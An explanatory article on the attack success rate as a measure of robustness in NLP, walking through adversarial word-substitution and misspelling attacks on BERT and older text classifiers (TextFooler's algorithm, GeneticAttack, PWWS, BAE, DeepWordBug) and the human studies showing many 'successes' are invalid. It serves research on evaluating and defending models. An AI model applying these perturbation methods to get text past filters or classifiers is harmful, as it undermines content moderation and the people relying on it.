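# Attack success rate as a measure of robustness in natural language processing

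## Adversarial examples in text and how attack success is counted

An attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack makes a machine-learning system fail. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) report it as a measure of fragility. If an attack succeeds nine times in ten, they usually conclude that small changes of wording are enough to break the system. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what they counted as a success.

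Most of the early work attacked text classifiers, which are programs that assign a piece of text one label from a fixed list, normally with a confidence score for each label. A sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a news classifier sorts articles by topic. An entailment classifier takes two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From 2018 to 2020, the strongest targets were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that other researchers trained further on labelled examples of a single task. Researchers also attacked two older and weaker designs, the LSTM and the CNN.

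An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The idea came from image recognition. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition as x′ = x + Δx, where x is the original picture as a list of pixel values and Δx is the change. The size of Δx must stay under a limit ε, and the classifier must give x′ a different label from x. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two lists of values. If ε is small enough, a person cannot tell the pictures apart, so the correct label stays the same and nobody needs to check it.

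Words are separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, note that readers can perceive every change to a text, and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Attackers therefore try to keep the altered text similar to the original in some way. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* sorts attacks into those that keep the text looking similar, mostly through misspellings, and those that keep the meaning similar. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library of such attacks, gives an example where the second approach works well. A BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

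### The rate and the accuracy left over

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, define the attack success rate as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks. Researchers usually attempt an attack only on inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with. Alzantot and colleagues did so deliberately, to keep the model's ordinary mistakes from muddying the result. In full:

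attack success rate = correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors ÷ correctly classified inputs attacked

Many papers print a different number, the after-attack accuracy, which is the model's accuracy once every successful alteration has replaced its original. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly, and an attack flips 72 of those 90. The attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The classifier still gets 18 reviews right out of the full 100, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%. As long as the attack leaves the ten original mistakes alone, either number gives the other:

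after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A less accurate classifier that classifies 60 reviews correctly before the attack and gets 48 of those wrong after it has the same attack success rate, 80%, but a lower after-attack accuracy, 12%, because it misclassified more reviews before the attack.

Published results use the same calculation. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) report that their attack cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points out of 86.0, or a success rate of 86.6%. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, the attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%. This gives a success rate of 99.7%, the figure they report when comparing their attack with earlier ones. Researchers largely used success rate to compare competing attacks, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) call it "the core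 metric" in *BERT-ATTACK*.

### Four kinds of constraint

An attacker could easily flip a label by replacing the whole review, so an attack is meaningful only under constraints, which are rules the altered text must satisfy. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) count an attack as successful if the text fools the model and satisfies every constraint the attacker has adopted. They sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each using a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

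- Meaning (they call it semantics). "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" breaks this rule.
- Grammar. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is ungrammatical, though its sense is intact.
- Overlap, or how much of the original spelling survives. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" fails because too many characters differ. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to get from one text to the other.
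- Non-suspicion. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and is acceptable grammar, but a reader who knows the period would suspect tampering.

Changing a text without changing its meaning usually preserves the correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would change the correct label without changing the meaning.

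Which constraints matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, but someone distributing a pirated PDF may not care whether the text looks suspicious, since the people downloading it know it has been tampered with and want it anyway. Attacks that swap synonyms are designed to satisfy all four constraints, while attacks that misspell words drop the grammar constraint and rely on readers to correct the spelling.

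### Similarity scores

An attack may try hundreds of altered texts for one input, so a person cannot check each of them. Instead, software checks them and uses embeddings to compare their meaning with the original's.

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. Programs compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings also place "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar contexts, which is a flaw when the goal is to compare meanings. Counter-fitting adjusts the trained vectors to move known synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

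A sentence embedding likewise represents a whole sentence as a single list of numbers. Three of the six attacks described below compare sentences with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human similarity ratings at 0.782 on a standard set of sentence pairs, compared with 0.865 for a BERT model trained for the task. The encoder is therefore a useful but rough guide, and each attack that uses it has to set a cut-off score above which a text passes.

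### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, became the standard baseline for other attacks. It is a black-box attack, meaning that it sends texts to the classifier and receives labels and confidence scores but has no access to the model's internals.

1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label drops. If a deletion already flips the label, the rise in confidence for the new label counts as well. Very common words such as "the" and "when" then leave the list.
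2. Starting with the most influential word, find its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and discard any below a minimum similarity.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard those for which the sentence-similarity score falls too low.
5. Query the classifier with what is left. If one or more candidates flip the label, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

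When the words run out before the label flips, the attack has failed on that input.

One published example uses the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction. On short film reviews, which average 20 words, the attack on BERT changed 16.7% of the words and needed 166 queries per review. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's after-attack accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

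Jin and colleagues' paper sets the minimum similarity between words at 0.7, but according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the program they released uses 0.5. According to the same comment, their code omits a division by pi when it computes sentence similarity, so a nominal threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.841 on the corrected scale. Hauser and colleagues convert this to a cosine of 0.878. The word check was therefore looser than the paper stated, and the sentence check was stricter than its nominal threshold. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words, and it compares each new text with the previous altered version rather than the original, so small changes in meaning can add up. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that TextFooler's output often violates the constraints it is meant to meet.

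### The other standard attacks

GeneticAttack, published by Alzantot and colleagues a year before TextFooler, uses a different search method. It keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. In each of up to 20 rounds, it combines pairs of copies, favouring those that bring the classifier closest to the wrong label, and makes another random word swap in each new copy. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", which moved the classifier from negative at 78.0% confidence to positive at 59.8%. An attempt counts as a failure if the rounds run out without success or the attack needs to change more words than its limit allows.

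*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary-like database of English. PWWS also swaps names of people, places and organisations for others of the same type. It orders the swaps by combining how much the best available replacement lowers the model's confidence in the correct label with how much blanking out the word lowers it.

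Two attacks from 2020 use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate replacements. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) hide a word and take BERT's top predictions for it. They acknowledge that for "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad", which fits the sentence but reverses its meaning, so they filter the predictions by sentence similarity. In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues leave the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions, reasoning that if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well. For sentiment tasks, they also use a dictionary to remove antonyms.

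DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, alters characters within words, turning "Team" into "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". A classifier with a fixed vocabulary has no entry for any of these and treats them all as the same "unknown" word. The model therefore loses the information the word carried, while a person can still understand it despite the typing error.

| Attack | Where replacements come from | Checks applied |
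|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack (2018) | 8 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding | Distance between words at most 0.5; a language model keeps the 4 that fit best; at most 20% of words changed (25% for entailment) |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Swapped, substituted, deleted or inserted characters | Edit distance, at most 30 in TextAttack |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | No similarity threshold |
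| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's top 48 predictions, original word visible | Sentence similarity at least 0.2; at most 40% of words changed; antonym filter for sentiment tasks in the paper |
| BAE (2020) | BERT's top 50 predictions, original word hidden | Same part of speech; sentence similarity at least 0.8 in the paper, 0.936 in TextAttack |

These were the standard tools of 2018 to 2020. By 2020 the TextAttack library offered 16 attacks from the literature, each runnable with a single command, and 82 trained models to test them on. Hauser and colleagues used it for their experiments, as did others who later checked the attacks. The classifiers these attacks broke are now several generations old. Most current work on attack success concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model comply with requests it should refuse.

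As the table suggests, two success rates are comparable only if the attacks had to pass comparable checks. When Morris and colleagues reran GeneticAttack in TextAttack against an LSTM on IMDB reviews, it succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% in the original paper. They had expected a drop because their version applies a stricter check on whether a word fits its context. The comparison is imperfect because the rerun also used a different model and covered only 100 reviews.

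### Validity and naturalness

None of the automatic checks establishes how a person would judge the altered text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) distinguish validity from naturalness. An altered text is valid if readers give it the same label as the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it.

A text can be valid or natural without being both. "The food was bad" is natural, but it is invalid as an altered version of "the food was good". The line with "compares thee" is unnatural, but anyone sorting poems by topic would give it the same label as the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues discuss a fake news story that evaded a detector after an attack inserted names such as "Donald Hobo". Nobody would believe the altered story, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such a text poses no real threat, because fake news, spam and phishing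 have to fool people as well as filters. Their argument is convincing for deception but weaker where readers don't mind altered text, as with the pirated PDF.

Validity also requires less than preserved meaning. Changing a review's praise for the acting to praise for the music changes what the review says but leaves it positive. Jin and colleagues ask for validity, preserved meaning and fluent language, but their formal definition of a valid adversarial example requires only that the prediction change and that a computed similarity score stay above a threshold. The program that searches for successful attacks also checks whether they meet these conditions.

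After running their attack, Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. They reported this next to their 97% success rate but did not deduct the mismatches from it. An invalid text that passes the automatic checks therefore raises the success rate as much as a valid one. Robustness, however, means giving correct outputs under every valid alteration in a stated set. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier made no mistake.

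## Why raising the success rate favours invalid examples

Changes that raise an attack's success rate also tend to produce more invalid successes, because of how attacks choose their texts. Researchers therefore can't treat invalid successes as random noise.

### Looser constraints and a perfect classifier

The attack space of a film review is the set of all altered versions that an attack's rules allow. An attack that could try every version would succeed if at least one changed the classifier's answer. Loosening a constraint, for instance by lowering the minimum similarity score, adds new versions to this set and removes none. The attack would therefore still succeed on every review where it succeeded before and might succeed on others, so its success rate cannot fall.

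A text with W words and T possible replacements for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, according to Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) in *Searching for a Search Method*. For a 20-word review with 50 replacements per word, that is about 10^34, so real attacks search only some of them. A selective search can occasionally do worse in a larger space, because a promising early swap may lead it away from a success it would otherwise have found. Still, a larger space generally raises the success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed any one of three constraints from a strict attack, its success rate rose on all five datasets they tried.

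Some of the added candidates are harmless, such as a good synonym that the similarity score had ranked too low. Others change the correct label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success, although a careful reader might well have judged the altered review negative too.

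A classifier that always gives the label a careful reader would give can still have a high attack success rate. If the attack space for a review contains a text whose correct label differs from the original's, the classifier will change its answer on that text, and the attack will count as a success. With exhaustive search, the measured success rate equals the share of inputs whose attack space contains at least one such text, which could be nearly all of them under loose constraints. To score 0%, the classifier would have to keep the original label even when a change in meaning had made it wrong.

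Most attacks, including TextFooler, also favour the candidates that most lower the model's confidence in the original label. Yoo and colleagues note that this assumes the label is still correct. But changing a positive review into a negative one is one of the surest ways to lower an accurate classifier's confidence in "positive". The better the classifier, the more strongly this way of choosing candidates favours invalid texts.

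Word counts by Hauser and colleagues fit this account. In Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, 75% of the words that PWWS removed were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 34% of the words it inserted. This does not prove that the labels changed, because a word can be common in negative reviews without being negative. A classifier misled by such a word has a real flaw.

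### When resisting attacks makes a model worse

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the opposite failure, in which the model keeps its answer even though the correct label has changed. They changed 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten "3" so that people read it as a "5", but models trained to resist small changes still answered "3".

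One model that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for 87% of the test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 40% of the brightness range. No attack within that limit could succeed on those images. Tramèr and colleagues then made images within the same limit that people labelled as a different digit. The model's label matched people's on 60% of the images made automatically and 12% of those made by hand.

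The same trade-off appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT on an entailment task while randomly swapping words for synonyms. This cut the success rate of a synonym attack from 36% to 11%. They also ran an attack that replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same. Its success rate rose from 56% to 63%. In a related task, a BERT model still labelled two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them. The antonym rate is also an imperfect measure because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an antonym does not always change the correct label. Even so, the fall from 36% to 11% on its own would make the training look like a pure improvement.

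A better similarity score would help, but only up to a point. A distance measure is fully reliable if any two inputs with the same correct label are closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. Software that screened out every invalid text would therefore already be able to do the task the classifier is being tested on.

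### What competition on the rate encourages

A researcher can raise the success rate by improving the search or by loosening the constraints, and the rate alone does not show which happened. Yoo and colleagues found that papers proposing a new search method often change the attack space at the same time. They cite one that claimed to beat GeneticAttack but set no constraint to preserve meaning. TextFooler's published advantage over GeneticAttack also came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%, although GeneticAttack's search needed over 40 times as many queries.

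Hauser and colleagues believe that researchers neglected meaning because attacks with record success rates "are easier to publish", but they did not measure this. Even researchers acting in good faith, if they try several thresholds and publish the version with the highest success rate, will usually publish one with a loose threshold.

Some recent work competes on measures other than success rate. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with four others that also use only the model's predicted label, not its confidence. All five begin by replacing random words with synonyms until the label flips, so they have the same success rate, 90.7% against BERT on short film reviews with 50 queries allowed per review. They differ in how much of the original text they then restore. The oldest attack's final texts differed from the originals in 31% of their words, compared with 14%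 for LBA.

Even so, many of the successes look invalid. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label short reviews that had been altered with a budget of 100 queries. Between 63% and 70% of their answers matched the original label, depending on the attack, and LBA had the highest rate. Some of the mismatches may come from reviews that were already hard to classify, but probably not all, because GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly.

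### Errors in both directions

Readers of a success rate usually want to know a model's true vulnerability, which is the share of attacked inputs for which some valid alteration, from a stated set, fools the model. The measured rate departs from it in two ways:

measured success rate = true vulnerability − vulnerable inputs on which the attack failed + invulnerable inputs on which it "succeeded" with an invalid text

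Each term is a share of the inputs attacked. Suppose that 40 of 100 reviews have a valid alteration that fools the model. A loosely constrained attack finds valid alterations for 20 of them, fails on the other 20, and fools the model with invalid texts on 30 reviews that have no successful valid alteration. Its measured success rate is 50%. A strict attack finds valid alterations for 15 reviews and has no invalid successes, so its measured rate is 15%. The true rate is 40% in both cases, so a measured rate can be higher or lower than the true one.

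Weak search is one of several causes of low success rates, and it alone can leave many successful attacks unfound. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with several search methods in the same attack space. A search that ranked words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler's does, succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts at once, reached 47.2% with about 100 times as many queries. Some of the extra successes may be invalid, but the deletion-based search clearly left much of the space unexplored.

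*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an input as broken if any of the attacks tried breaks it. This leaves fewer vulnerable inputs undetected, but it also pools the attacks' invalid successes, so the combined rate can overstate vulnerability by more than any single attack's rate does.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes found to be valid gives the valid success rate. True vulnerability cannot be lower than this rate, because each valid success shows that one input is vulnerable, but it can be higher. Only an exhaustive search, or a proof that no alteration in the set changes the answer, would give an upper limit.

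### How a ranking can reverse

The following invented example compares two attacks on the same model and the same 1,000 inputs.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes counted | 900 (90%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of successes that are valid | 5% | 90% |
| Valid successes | 45 (4.5%) | 180 (18%) |

A's success rate is four and a half times B's (90% against 20%), but B has four times as many valid successes. The model's true vulnerability is at least 18%, and neither success rate is an estimate of it.

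In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), one attack's success rate against the language model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6% when the definition of success required the true label to stay the same. In one comparison of attacks on chat models in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest raw rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false successes. Hauser and colleagues conclude that a rate of 10–20% with valid examples and a good analysis of them is worth much more than a rate of 80–90% with nonsensical words.

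A ranking by success rate would still hold if the share of valid examples were about the same for every attack. Fixing the constraints makes this more likely, so it makes sense to compare search methods in the same attack space, as Yoo and colleagues do. Comparisons between models can still mislead under identical constraints. A model that is more sensitive to meaning will change its answer on more of the invalid texts, so it may show a higher success rate than a worse model.

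### One valid example is enough to prove a flaw

Defenders of these attacks can reply that invalid examples do no harm, because a single valid one proves that the model has a flaw. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" reversed BERT's prediction. No reader would change the label because of that edit, and the example would show the same flaw even if the attack had also produced a thousand invalid ones.

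In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to standard language-understanding tasks and found that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. They discarded those and built a test set from the rest and from examples written by people. ELECTRA, one of the strongest models of the time, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on the new set. The attacks had found real weaknesses even though most of the examples they generated were invalid.

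The reply justifies using attacks to find flaws, but not using their success rate to measure how common those flaws are. One valid example shows that true vulnerability is above zero, but the true figure could still be 2% or 80%. The ELECTRA score does not settle the figure either. Wang and colleagues kept a machine-generated example only if it fooled several models, so the score measures performance on selected hard cases.

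A real attacker may need only one success, but it has to be a valid one. A spammer, for example, needs a version of a particular message that gets past the filter and still works as spam. Measuring how often that is possible means counting only valid successes.

A high success rate also does not identify the examples most useful for repairing a model. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) compared several sets of adversarial examples for an entailment task, counting only those whose labels people had verified. TextFooler's examples had the highest success rate but did not improve robustness when used for training, while four sets with lower rates helped much more.

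### The same problem in images

Image attacks were thought to avoid this problem because they change pixels only slightly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". The usual limit allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their best model, which set a record at the time, correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under attack.

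Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the model had got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. They predict that models will level off at roughly the same accuracy, however large they become.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of the wrong class, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. The exact count is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the research team. Some errors also reflect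 how hard tiny photographs are to recognise, although people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images.

The model's strength probably contributed to the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacked images fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. When they removed the 727 invalid images from the test, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

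## TextFooler under stricter rules: the 2020 reevaluation

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler in 2019, they reported a high success rate and said that its altered texts kept the label, meaning and grammar of the originals, which they asked people to check. In 2020 Morris and colleagues ran a similar check with a more pointed question and more judges, and the texts did much worse. They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people generally agreed that the altered texts kept the original meaning. On all five datasets they tried, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from at least 85% to under 15%.

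### The original human evaluation

Jin and colleagues had people rate 100 film reviews altered to fool an LSTM and 100 sentence pairs altered to fool BERT. The pairs came from SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions. Two native English speakers completed each rating task. Their labels for the altered texts matched those of the originals 92% of the time for the reviews and 85% for SNLI. They also rated whether each altered text was similar in meaning to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Grammar ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI.

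If these figures are taken at face value, most of TextFooler's successes were valid. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, a success rate of 95.5%. If 15% of those successes had changed the correct label, the attack would still have validly succeeded on about 81% of the attacked pairs.

But the study was small, with two judges and 100 texts, and Jin and colleagues themselves listed three kinds of error in the output. TextFooler sometimes picked a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". It made grammatical mistakes, such as replacing "biking" with "motorcycle". It could also change the correct answer, for example by turning "a kid is running" into "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a first sentence that describes a kid running.

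### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues objected to the question that earlier studies had asked their judges. People may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even when the one word that differs changes the meaning. For this reason, they argue that the wording of the ready-made "semantic similarity" questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing site where they recruited judges, makes synonym attacks look better than they are.

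Morris and colleagues showed each judge the original and altered texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. The judge rated their agreement with the statement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average rating of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for considering the meaning preserved. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples at random and collected ten ratings of each.

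TextFooler's examples, made to fool BERT, were rated 3.28 on average. The averages were 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on short film reviews and 3.05 on Yelp, all close to "not sure". GeneticAttack's examples, made to fool an LSTM, averaged 2.70, on the "disagree" side of the scale. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it checks sentence similarity and GeneticAttack does not. TextFooler also changed fewer words, altering 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews when attacking BERT, whereas GeneticAttack altered 14.7% when Alzantot and colleagues tested it on an LSTM.

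Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the new rating of 3.37 for short film reviews becomes 0.59, well below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported for the same dataset. The wording of the question probably accounts for part of the gap, but the judges and the attacked model also differed, and Morris and colleagues did not put both questions to the same people. For GeneticAttack, Alzantot and colleagues had used a similarity scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). They described an average of 2.23 as a small difference, although the midpoint is 2.5.

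An average of 3.28 could mean that every text was slightly off, or that half were fine and half were nonsense, so it does not show how many examples were acceptable. Judges also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer for a given text. Nobody can therefore use the 3.28 to correct TextFooler's success rate. It is also compatible with the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found, because a review can stay positive even when its meaning changes.

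### Grammar errors and detectable changes

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a rule-based proofreading program. It flagged more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. TextFooler's share was 61.2% on Yelp and 52.8% on IMDB but 28.3% on short movie reviews, probably because the attack has to change more words in a long text.

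Many of the errors were ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, LanguageTool found 328 errors like "can't compares", compared with 25 in the originals. Errors like "to knew" rose from 2 to 123. A filter could look for such errors without analyzing the text's meaning.

Judges also guessed whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing. They recognized altered reviews 57% of the time and mistook real ones for altered 19% of the time. TextFooler's changes were therefore noticeable on average, though judges often missed them. Morris and colleagues did not repeat the test on longer reviews because reading them takes too long.

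### TFAdjusted and the fall in success

Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted to see how much of the success rate would remain under a higher standard. It searches exactly as TextFooler does but applies three stricter checks at every step.

The first rule requires a replacement word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original in the counter-fitted embedding, whereas TextFooler's released code accepts 0.5. Morris and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold by showing people pairs of words and asking whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning.

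The second check sets a minimum similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts. The researchers generated examples at five cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per cut-off. They chose 0.98 because judges on average agreed that the examples at that cut-off preserved the original meaning. The similarity score comes from a BERT model trained to compare sentences, whereas TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, so the thresholds of the two attacks are not on the same scale. Finally, LanguageTool rejects any altered text that introduces a grammatical error.

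The paper's main before-and-after comparison gives these results for attacks on BERT. MultiNLI is an entailment dataset that draws on speech, fiction and government reports.

| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
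| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Attack success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The texts that still fooled BERT were clearly better, although the rating for Yelp stayed just under the threshold of 4. Judges could now tell altered short reviews from real ones only 58.8% of the time. The share of examples with new grammatical errors fell to zero on every dataset, but this was guaranteed because the program that counted the errors had already removed every text in which it found one.

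Morris and colleagues also print ten attempted attacks, chosen at random from the short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In the review where both succeeded, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". Some of the successes that TFAdjusted lost should not have counted. TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", and a classifier that changes its answer after edits like these may well be correct.

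### The constraint that mattered most

Because TFAdjusted changed several things at once, Morris and colleagues removed its constraints one at a time. The word threshold made by far the largest difference. Without it, the success rate rose to between 52.9% on short film reviews and 87.1% on IMDB. Removing the sentence threshold brought it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar check added less than 2 points on any dataset. (In this comparison the full attack's rate on MultiNLI is 14.3%, not the 14.8% of the main results.)

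On IMDB, the attack with no word threshold succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler itself (87.1% against 85.0%), even though it still had to meet a sentence threshold of 0.98 and pass a grammar checker. A sentence threshold that looks strict can evidently reject very little.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, offer an explanation. They swapped between one and ten words in news articles and measured how far the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score fell. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even when they replaced the original words with random common ones, the average score stayed roughly above 0.80. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly. Chiang and Lee point out that nobody trained these encoders to distinguish sentences that share most of their words, which a synonym attack requires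 them to do.

### The same search methods under the same constraints

Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, at 99.7% to 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI. The two attacks had different constraints and, on SNLI, different goals. GeneticAttack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler could succeed with any wrong label.

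Morris and colleagues ran both searches under both sets of constraints, against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, to separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints.

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's under both loose and strict constraints, reversing the published ranking, but under the strict constraints it needed 164 times as many queries. Its lead there was about 14 reviews in 1,000 and might have disappeared in another sample. Its lead under the loose constraints, about 39 in 1,000, is more reliable.

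Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search method shifted it by at most 4. TextFooler's starting success rate against BERT on short film reviews is 91.1% in this comparison and 86.6% in the main results, so the fall to 10.6% is at least 76 points.

In a follow-up from the same research group, Yoo and colleagues compared more search methods in three fixed attack spaces. GeneticAttack's search again beat a TextFooler-style search, in 14 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and attack space. They also tested beam search, which keeps the eight most promising altered texts at each step and builds on them. GeneticAttack's search was rarely the best choice, because beam search did at least as well in 14 of the 15 combinations and needed fewer queries in 11.

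### Training on the stricter examples

If TFAdjusted's examples are better, they might also be more useful for training a model to resist attacks. Earlier evidence on this kind of training conflicted. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, its after-attack accuracy on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of GeneticAttack's examples to an LSTM's training data and found no benefit on new reviews, although the retrained model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly.

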